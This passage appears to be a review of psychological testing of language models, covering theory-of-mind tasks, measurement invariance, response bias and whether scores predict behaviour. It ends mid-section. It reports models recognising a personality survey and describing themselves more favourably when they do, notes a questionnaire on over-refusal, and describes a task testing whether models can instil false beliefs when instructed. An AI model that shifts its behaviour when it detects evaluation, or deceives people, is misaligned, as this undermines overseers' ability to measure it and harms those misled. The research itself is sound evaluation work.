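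The effect of instruction training is clearest in PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which have the same size and initial training. Google then trained Flan-PaLM on instructions. Flan-PaLM scored 25 points higher than PaLM on Street and colleagues' mental-state statements and 34 points higher on the factual ones, so much of the gain seems to come from learning to answer questions properly. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the options were written as "true or false" and 47% when they were written as "false or true", while Flan-PaLM's answers barely changed.

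Van Duijn and colleagues propose that instruction training also teaches a model to take its partner's perspective, because it rewards cooperative answers. None of their base models reached the children's overall average, even though the researchers rewrote the questions as sentences to complete. But the base models struggled with the plain memory questions too, so their low scores don't show a specific problem with reasoning about other minds.

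The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Gong and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. R1 did better on ToMBench, a broad test of social understanding (80% against 76%), but worse on conversations (75% against 78%) and much worse on the nested beliefs in HiToM (55% against 69%). OpenAI's o3 also did worse on HiToM at higher reasoning effort.

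However, HiToM is a poor test for this question. Each of its 600 questions appears twice in different prompts, and You and colleagues found that for 138 of them the two copies have different official answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question can't score more than 88.5%. On You and colleagues' own questions, turning reasoning on raised the four large models' average from about 20% to about 60% at the fourth order, and by nearly as much at the fifth. De Haan and colleagues also found that reasoning helped with altered stories. Reasoning probably helps with long chains of beliefs if the model has room to finish reasoning.

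### A bias that people have and GPT-5 doesn't

On some tests a model can be more accurate than people because it lacks a human bias. One such bias is the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let what they know affect their estimates of what others believe. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom measured it in 2007 with a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. While she is away, her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes how one group of adults learned that the violin was now in the red container, while another learned only that it was in a different one. Everyone then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

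Vicki's belief is the same in both cases, but the people who knew about the red container thought her 11 percentage points more likely to look there. The bias was stronger when the red container stood where the blue one had been.

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot's experiment with GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, published in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), used the same task. GPT-5 always gave the blue container about 100%, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o gave it 43% when it wasn't told where the violin was and about 77% when it was, the opposite of the human bias.

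The human bias is real but smaller than Birch and Bloom's result suggested. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven large experiments and found an effect less than half the size of the original, equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.20 rather than 0.47. *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports 0.31. At 0.20, if we compare one person who knows where the violin is with one who doesn't, the first will give the more biased answer only about 56% of the time.

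GPT-5 does better than people if a test counts the blue container as the right answer. People gave that container a probability of only 59% to 71%, depending on what they knew. Some of this caution is reasonable, because someone who comes home to find the containers rearranged might go to the old spot out of habit. Nobody has measured where people in Vicki's position look, so GPT-5's certainty could be less accurate than people's estimates.

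GPT-5's perfect score also departs from the human pattern. A psychologist who used the model in place of participants would conclude that the curse of knowledge doesn't exist. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers, it estimated 80% to 85% for the blue container, which is closer but still too high. In 15% to 21% of cases, its reasoning included the possibility that people's own knowledge might influence them.

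Other models differ from people in the opposite direction. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine models pictures of coloured blocks on a table, with one block hidden from a "director" on the far side. When the director asks for the largest block, the model should ignore the block the director can't see. Without reasoning, the models were right 71% of the time when naming the blocks the director could see, but only 12% of the time when choosing which block to move.

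The models' gap of 59 points is close to the gap for teenagers in an earlier study, while the gap for adults is about 44. But almost no individual model resembled a teenager. Across 12 scenes, seven of the nine models never chose the right block, Claude Opus 4.7 chose it once, and Gemini 3.0 Pro chose it every time. In a second test, the models described films of moving triangles. Adults tend to see one triangle coaxing or mocking another, and all nine models attributed less intention to the triangles than typical adults do. No model was closest to typical adults on both tests.

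## Checking that the test measures the same thing in a model

Comparing GPT-5 or Claude with typical adults makes sense only if a score means the same thing in a model as in a person. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they have standard ways to check it when they translate a test or give it to a new group of people. Since 2023, several teams have applied these checks to language models, but almost entirely with questionnaires about personality and attitudes, which have no wrong answers.

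### Equal scores, unequal abilities

A simple model of a test score is:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the score and η is the ability, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose η is 0 for the average adult and 1 for someone one standard deviation above average. The intercept τ is the typical score of someone with η = 0. The loading λ is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds, and ε is random error.

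On an invented test with a maximum score of 20, people have an intercept of 12 and a loading of 3. Leaving error aside, a person who scores 15 has an ability of 1. The table shows what the same score would mean if models had a different intercept or loading.

| Test-takers | τ | λ | Ability behind a score of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Models with a higher intercept | 15 | 3 | 0 |
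| Models with a lower loading | 12 | 1 | 3 |

The intercept could be higher in models if the scoring rewards something they do anyway. For example, the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale gives points for naming several emotions, and chatbots tend to list several. The loading, λ, could be lower if models had memorised the answers, because they would then get the items right whatever their ability. If λ is 0, the score contains no information about ability.

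Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition. At every level of ability, the distribution of scores F has to be the same in both groups:

F(x | η, group) = F(x | η)

A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. If it holds, a three-point gap between two models means as much as a three-point gap between two people, but we still can't compare the average model's score with the average person's.

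Researchers can't observe η directly, so they estimate loadings from how answers vary together. People who agree that they love parties also tend to agree that they make friends easily, which suggests that one trait influences both answers. Researchers use factor analysis to look for groups of items like these and to estimate how strongly each item loads on each factor.

This check requires many test-takers. Some studies count each run of a model such as GPT-4 as a separate test-taker, while others count the whole model as one and test many different models.

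### Agreeing with opposite statements

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated each of 56 models as one test-taker. Anyone can download 46 of them, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were commercial models such as Claude and GPT-5.4. The models took 29 instruments, which are scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which 20,993 people had also taken. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, with 1,507 people for comparison.

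Many questionnaires mix forward and reverse items. On an extraversion scale, a forward item might be "I start conversations on trains" and a reverse item "I hope nobody sits next to me". An extravert agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while someone who just likes to tick "agree" accepts both. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent's average answers should be:

forward average = θ + b

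reverse average = 6 − θ + b

Here θ is the trait and b is the response bias, a tendency towards high or low numbers whatever the item says. Solving for the two gives:

θ = 3 + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

b = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − 3

Someone who averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Someone who averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1.

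Differences in bias between respondents move the two averages in the same direction, while differences in the trait move them in opposite directions. The correlation between the averages is therefore positive if bias varies more and negative if the trait does. For the five personality traits, it ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the systematic variation between respondents, or 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

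These percentages cover only the Big Five, and they describe differences between models, not how much bias is in any one model's answers. If companies had trained all their models to have similar personalities, bias could account for most of the differences even if each model had little of it. Five of the downloadable models gave the same number for every item, although the correlations stayed positive without them. The commercial models' typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The percentages therefore apply more to downloadable models than to the chatbots most people use, and ten commercial models are too few for a separate estimate.

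On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally be evidence that a test measures one coherent trait, but the correlations between items fell to about zero on balanced instruments. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse items correlated −0.95 with the models' consistency and −0.41 with people's. When other studies report a high alpha for models, it may therefore only reflect a preference for one end of the scale.

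The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no reverse-scored items, so a model's tendency to choose one number regardless of the item could produce the flat profile that made some GPT-3 models look conservative. Meyer and colleagues did not test this questionnaire.

The problem also affects the choices between lotteries in the risk instruments, as well as self-descriptions. A model that seems to prefer the riskier gamble may only prefer option B. Testers can distinguish the two preferences by making the riskier gamble option A in some questions and option B in others. When an instrument was balanced in this way, the models' consistency also disappeared.

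An earlier study found a similar bias in individual models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with more than a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. Its measure of "agree bias" equals 2b in the notation above. This was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while people averaged about zero. GPT-4's bias was high but within the human range, larger than that of 89% of people.

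### Looking for the human factors

If a questionnaire measures the same traits in models as in people, factor analysis should find the same groups of items in both. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) checked this with 365 British adults and about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It used one questionnaire on six personality traits and another on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

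On average, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on cruelty and on rage at not getting what one feels entitled to, which looked alarming. But the runs that scored higher on dark traits such as these also scored higher on honesty and humility, with correlations of about +0.4. In people, these correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57, as one would expect. It is hard to imagine a character that is crueller the more honest and humble it is, so the test may not measure the same traits in GPT-3.5 as in people.

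The factor analyses mostly failed. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so there was no variation to analyse. For each of the other two models, answers to the different dark-trait items had too little in common to extract any factors. On the six-trait questionnaire, the expected structure fitted people's answers only moderately well and gave no usable result for either model. When the researchers repeated the analysis without specifying the structure in advance, people's answers formed mostly recognisable traits. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, a pattern that response bias would produce.

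Sühr and colleagues gave models a hundred short descriptions of characters, such as someone who loves hiking, to try to get more varied answers. The five factors found in people did not appear in any of the three models' answers. In the 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues examine one item, on being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In people, it has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explains about 6% of the variation.

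These results are weaker evidence than they appear. A hundred runs of one model resemble one woman filling in the same questionnaire a hundred times. Her answers would vary with her mood and attention, but nobody would expect that variation to have the same structure as the differences between people. The missing factors show that a model's random variation isn't organised like human personality, but the questionnaire may still distinguish one model from another. Having the model play different characters adds larger differences, but the test may then measure how well it plays a part.

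Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis works only if a model resembles a population. Meyer and colleagues avoided this assumption by comparing different models, and also found that the questionnaires didn't measure the intended traits.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

People who know they are taking a personality test often try to make a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found the same tendency in models. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 questions and started a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4 described itself more favourably when the batches were larger. Its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on the five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

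GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations across the five traits, only because of how the tester had divided up the questions. A shift that large would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Between batches of 1 and 10 questions, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

The researchers think the shift occurred because the models had identified what the questions were for. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions, even when the prompt contained only one question. This supports the explanation, though in a larger batch a model's earlier answers could also influence its later ones. The shift fell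 by about half when the researchers reverse-worded all the items, so a tendency to agree may account for part of it, but not all of it.

Meyer and colleagues measured a different bias. A model that answers in a way that makes it seem agreeable will agree with the forward items and disagree with the reverse ones, so their method counts the effect as a trait, and balanced wording does not prevent it. Meyer and colleagues also asked every question in a new conversation, which gave the models fewer clues. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measures flattering answers by giving the same questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make a good impression.

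### Tests with right answers

On a questionnaire, response bias can look like a normal personality. Sühr and colleagues mention a human sample whose average scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that gives the same number every time will score 3 on any balanced scale, which is within that range. On a balanced story test, giving the same answer every time leads to a score at chance level, as it did for LaMDA.

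The exception is a test like the faux pas stories, on which Llama 2 outscored people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses that result as an example of how response bias can create an illusion of competence. A high score on a test with balanced answers is therefore much better evidence than a high score on a questionnaire.

Models' tendency to give answers that make them look good is a problem for some tests with answer keys. On the Geneva tests of managing emotions, for example, a model that describes itself in the best light will get points for choosing constructive reactions. This bias hardly matters in the story about Nadia's bicycle, because neither "shed" nor "garage" makes the model look better.

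Even without these biases, a story test may not measure the same ability in both groups. For items that are either right or wrong, item response theory replaces the straight line with a curve:

P(right) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(η − d)))

The discrimination a corresponds to the loading and is high if the item separates able test-takers from less able ones. The difficulty d corresponds to the intercept, and g is the chance of guessing right. An item shows "differential item functioning" if test-takers from two groups have equal ability but different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose a story has a = 1 and g = 0 in both groups, but d = −1 for people and d = 2 for models. At an ability of 1, a person has an 88% chance of answering correctly and a model has a 27% chance.

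Some of the altered false belief stories may work differently in people and models. In one, Mia had told Lucy that she was going to move the orange juice, and most people gave the right answer but GPT-4 didn't. This difference alone doesn't show that the story works differently, since GPT-4 might just have had less of the same ability. To put people and models on one scale of ability, researchers need anchor items, which work the same way in both groups. They can then check whether results on the other items differ by more than ability predicts. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors to compare benchmark questions in different languages with their English versions. Finding anchors for people and models is harder, because nobody knows in advance which stories work the same way in both.

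No published study seems to have checked whether theory of mind tests measure the same thing in models as in people, and probably none has for emotion tests either. The closest work uses language tests and much older models. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) estimated the difficulty of each item separately for people and for models. In *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022), the models' answers predicted some properties of the items in people better than simple baselines did, but not how strongly the items correlated with each other.

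The correlations matter because they determine the loadings. The same items can be difficult for people and models even if they don't measure the same ability in both. Schlegel and colleagues found that item difficulty was similar to some extent on emotion tests (r = 0.46). The 2022 study had a small human sample, so its negative result is tentative.

Researchers can also compare how people and models arrive at their choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people and about 50 or more runs of each model played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm. The researchers fitted several formulas to the choices. In one, the player learns only from past rewards. In another, the player also tracks the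 employer's habits, and in a third, the player allows for how the employer reacts to the player's own moves. The third fitted people's choices best.

The game also shows that a model can score higher without being able to predict its opponent, which is the ability the score is supposed to measure. When the prompt told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's next move before choosing, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were significantly less accurate than a coin toss. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped by making Gemini harder to exploit.

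### Should researchers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues (2026) argue that, without new evidence, a model's score on a human psychological test can't be interpreted the way a person's can. Similarly, a reading of zero from a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm doesn't mean that the robot is dead. A psychological test returns a number for whatever takes it, but its designers chose and calibrated the items for a particular group of people.

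Sühr and colleagues also object that many comparisons can't count against the idea that a model has a personality. If a model's personality scores are close to the human average, a researcher can call them human-like, and if they are far from it, the researcher can say that the model has a different personality. Sühr and colleagues would rather start from the ways models actually differ and build tests for those. Testers of models have advantages over psychologists, since they can change a model's training data, ask it thousands of questions and start afresh each time.

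Lin agrees with much of this, and calls the usual practice of comparing models' results on human tests with human data "the wrong starting point". But he treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test itself, so a human test can support a modest claim about a model even if it can't support an ambitious one. Describing how a model behaves requires the least evidence, claiming that it can stand in for human participants requires more, and using it to explain human thought requires the most.

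Lin wants researchers to establish reliability first, because it limits everything else. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with any other measure can't be expected to exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. After that come five kinds of evidence. For the claim that GPT-4 understands faux pas, they would be:

- **Content:** the stories cover enough different kinds of blunder.
- **Response processes:** the answers depend on what the speaker knew, as Strachan and colleagues tested by changing the final remark.
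- **Internal structure:** the items correlate with each other as they do in people.
- **Relations to other variables:** the scores go together with other signs of the same ability.
- **Consequences:** acting on the score does no harm, for instance when an autistic user relies on the model to interpret a conversation.

For personality questionnaires, the evidence supports Sühr and colleagues. Models' scores depend on the direction of the wording and the number of questions in the prompt, and the factors found in human answers don't appear in the models' answers. The objection that comparisons can't fail is less convincing for story tests, because GPT-4 could have failed the false belief stories and did fail several altered versions. Human data were useful there too, because they showed which of those failures people share.

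Writing a new test for models doesn't guarantee validity either. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five factors, which stayed nearly the same across two halves of the runs, so the questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. But when the models chose between actions in short scenarios, their ranking was unrelated to their ranking by self-ratings (r = −0.07), and the self-ratings barely predicted behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that human tests of sexism, racism and morality were moderately reliable in models, but that this didn't guarantee validity.

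The rating format may be a bigger problem than the human origin of the questions. Lin describes a study in which Ye and colleagues measured values from text that models wrote freely. The results largely matched the circular pattern Shalom Schwartz found in human values, in which neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. This suggests that some human concepts may apply to models if researchers measure them differently.

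Lin's approach seems better suited to story tests, but nobody has yet completed it for one. The evidence on internal structure is missing, and collecting it would require a large and varied sample of models. Sühr and colleagues point out that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from the same few models. Lin also doesn't say how much evidence is enough, so a researcher could complete one or two steps and still make the ambitious claim.

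Comparisons among models may be safer than comparisons with people. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) had 20 models choose between two acceptable courses of action in scenarios about cultural values. Changing the topic, the role or the language could shift a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. If a shift affects all the models about equally, their ranking can stay the same, but their percentiles relative to people will change because the human scores don't.

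## Checking whether scores predict behaviour outside the test

People who use a chatbot to write reference letters or give advice care more about how it will treat the people it deals with than about whether its test scores mean the same as a person's. A test without measurement invariance could still help them if models with better scores behaved better. Researchers can check this by giving models both a test and a realistic task.

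### Questionnaires and everyday requests

Jung and colleagues checked this for sexism, racism and morality with 17 models, most of them from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Gemini families. The sexism questionnaire has 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended", and the racism questionnaire has eight questions about Black people. They measured morality with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models answered each question separately, in five runs.

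To measure reliability, the researchers reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, then counted how many answers stayed the same. The table shows the average percentage of unchanged answers across the 17 models.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57 | 62 | 63 |
| Reversed options | 65 | 62 | 58 |
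| Different punctuation | 92 | 89 | 88 |

People also change some of their answers when the wording changes, and most models were about as consistent as the 144 people in the United States who answered both wordings. Reversing the order of the options doesn't change the meaning, so it should barely affect the answers, but Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on sexism. Gemma 3 1B changed all its answers on racism when the options were reversed and none when only the punctuation changed, which is what would happen if it always chose the first option in the list.

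The scores on different tests were related in roughly the way they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (r = 0.47). Models that scored higher on respect for authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (r = 0.43), and those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (r = −0.37). None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, which with 17 models requires a correlation of about 0.48 in either direction, but Jung and colleagues take them as confirmation that the expected relationships exist in models.

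Questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour for both sexism and racism, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. To test sexism, the researchers had each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, and counted the stereotyped words. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters. To test racism, they asked the models where a white or a Black person moving to a large American city should live, and compared how prosperous the suggested neighbourhoods were.

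Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. For racism, model size may also matter. On an index that combines seven measures such as income and unemployment, the neighbourhoods suggested to white users scored better than those suggested to Black users by 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 3.21 for the 72B version. The gap was only 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, perhaps because it had learned too little about the cities. Larger models may have learned more about which answers sound prejudiced and about where Black people live. That could produce a negative correlation without any hidden attitude, though Black users would still get worse suggestions.

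The measures of behaviour have problems too. The published list of "communal" words, which the researchers treat as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". If they used the list as printed, a letter about Kelly's achievements would score as more stereotyped than the same letter about Joseph, because "her" in "her achievements" would count as a communal word and "his" would not.

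For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported the value in question. In one dilemma, Julia is deciding whether to tell her colleagues about an event her boss deliberately excluded them from. Keeping quiet counts as respect for authority. The table shows the percentage of dilemmas in which the advice supported each value. It covers 16 models and leaves out one that didn't follow the instructions well enough.

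| Value | Dilemmas | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 60 | 23 | 28 | 34 |
| Care | 37 | 44 | 56 | 64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 59 | 65 | 71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 32 | 37 | 46 |
| Purity | 44 | 39 | 51 | 57 |

The correlations between these figures and the questionnaire scores were negative or weakly positive. But the models' advice was so similar that it would be hard to rank them even with a good questionnaire. On fairness, the highest- and lowest-scoring models differed by about five dilemmas out of 43. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 88% of the answers they checked, so it may also misjudge about five answers in 43, although some of these errors would cancel out. The dilemmas don't always measure the intended value either. Advising someone to confront a friend about her body odour counts as support for purity, but it could equally reflect a belief in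 honesty.

### Answering questions about a belief and using it

With theory of mind, researchers can make the test and the behaviour depend on the same belief. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask the model whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, and whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. They then tell it that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

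| Model | What the character knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character lacked the information, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that the character would act as if they had it. A high score on the usual kind of theory of mind question would not have revealed this inconsistency.

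The design of the test probably exaggerates the gap. The character is unaware in every story, so the right answer about their knowledge is always "no", while the right answer about whether they acted reasonably is always "yes". A model that tends to answer "no" will do well on the first question and badly on the second. This may be why the smallest Llama 3.2 model scored 92% on what characters know while a model three times its size scored 62%. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea but an understandable mistake. Neither problem affects the question about what the character will do, where the model chooses between two actions.

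Gu and colleagues also tried reminding the models of their own answers about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting actions rose from 67% to 97%, and its score for judging them rose from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o improved to 83% on predicting actions but only 42% on judging them. So the models had often failed to use what they could work out about the character's knowledge. But with the reminder, a model no longer has to recognise which fact matters, and that is part of the task.

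Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three smaller models and found that the size of the gap depends on the test. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% on questions about what characters know and 29% on questions about what they will do. On OpenToM, another set of stories, each model's scores for recognising attitudes and for reasoning about beliefs differed by at most 9 points. On a third test, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7 points higher on questions about how mental states change than on questions about what they are.

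A change that improves a model's answers to one kind of question can worsen its answers to another. When the prompt included a solved question from a similar story, Llama's score for predicting actions rose from 29% to 66%, but its score for judging them fell from 26% to 14%.

In all these tests, the model still only answers questions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap". Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. They measured performance by regret, the amount by which a player falls short of the best possible result:

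regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Someone who always plays paper against rock has a regret of 0, while someone who plays at random has a regret of about 1.

Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt included the opponent's next move.

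The prediction score may overstate what the models knew about the opponent, so they didn't necessarily ignore something they had understood. After reading "rock" 50 times, a program that continues text will probably write "rock" again, whether or not it has any representation of an opponent.

A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the reverse pattern. It predicted the opponent's move correctly only 64% of the time, yet its regret was only 0.07. Had it followed its predictions, its regret would have been 0.54. But its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that responded to its moves.

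### Playing against someone who adapts

A player can beat an opponent who always plays rock without considering what that opponent believes. Sohail and colleagues had 251 people and various models (2,099 runs) play two games against opponents that adapt. In the inspection game from the previous section, the player is an employee who works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect.

A player in the employee's role who uses first-order reasoning estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that. With second-order reasoning, the employee also considers that the employer is watching the employee's habits. For example, after working for several rounds, the employee may expect fewer inspections and therefore decide to shirk.

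The researchers ran most models with two prompts, an ordinary one and one with instructions to predict the employer's next move first. The table shows the average payoff per round.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| People | about 27 | – |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt did not differ significantly from people in earnings, and all the others earned less. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, whereas people shirked in about two-thirds. An employer can easily exploit shirking that frequent.

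Asking the models to predict what the employer would do raised payoffs a lot, but accurate prediction doesn't always seem to be the reason. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did not, and its payoffs may have risen mainly because it no longer always shirked.

The paper also describes the procedure in two ways. In one, the model makes a prediction and then chooses. In the other, the prediction was "used to select the corresponding rational choice". If the researchers' software made that selection, the higher payoffs don't show that the models could act on their own predictions.

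In rock-paper-scissors, players faced each of three opponents for 40 rounds. One didn't reason about the player's beliefs, one used first-order reasoning and one used second-order reasoning. The best strategy is to think exactly one step further than the opponent. The models chose between the letters J, Q and Z instead of rock, paper and scissors, so that a preference for familiar words wouldn't affect their choices.

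GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. For each step up in the opponent's reasoning, the average score per round fell by 0.03 points for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction halved this decline but did not significantly change its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues also used the moves to estimate how deeply each player thought the opponent was reasoning. GPT-5's moves fitted the right level against every opponent, while people's clearly fitted it only against the simplest one. This analysis leaves out the 45% of rounds in which the estimate was unclear. Players whose moves fitted the right level more often didn't score significantly higher, so better reasoning about the opponent may not be the main reason for GPT-5's lead. GPT-5 may also have benefited from a prompt that listed the last ten rounds, while people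 had to remember them and choose within three seconds.

### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the false belief test in which the player has to create a character's belief rather than report it. The player does this by moving people and objects between rooms. In a practice task, Olivia has to end up believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The player can put the laptop in the drawer while she watches, send her out of the room and then move it to the cabinet.

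Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks. Each person did 15, so each task had one human attempt. The models also took a question-and-answer version, in which they read a story where the same goals were achieved and had to answer every question about it correctly to pass. The table shows pass rates on the 440 tasks that included a false belief.

| Test-taker | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
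| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| People | – | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The question scores separate the two old Haiku models from the rest but don't help rank the four best models. Of those four, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but was the worst at acting, while GPT-5 had the lowest question score but was by far the best at acting.

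On individual tasks, answering the questions correctly also only weakly predicts success in the acting version. GPT-5 succeeded in the acting version 73% of the time when it had failed the questions about the task, compared with 82% when it had answered them correctly. The correlation between passing the two versions of a task was 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude 3 Haiku passed 88% of the tasks that involved only true beliefs, about the same as people and GPT-5, but just one of the 440 with a false belief. Combining the two kinds of task would have hidden this difference too. A player can create a true belief just by letting the character see what is happening, but creating a false one also requires controlling what the character misses.

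The human score is a rough benchmark. Slater and colleagues admitted only people who had passed two practice tasks, which probably raised the average. The models worked with text, while people used a visual interface because they had done unexpectedly badly with a text version in a pilot study. The difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant. GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than people's did.

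The task measures whether a model can mislead someone when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. Unlike real people, the characters also go wherever the player sends them.

### How well the tests predict behaviour in people

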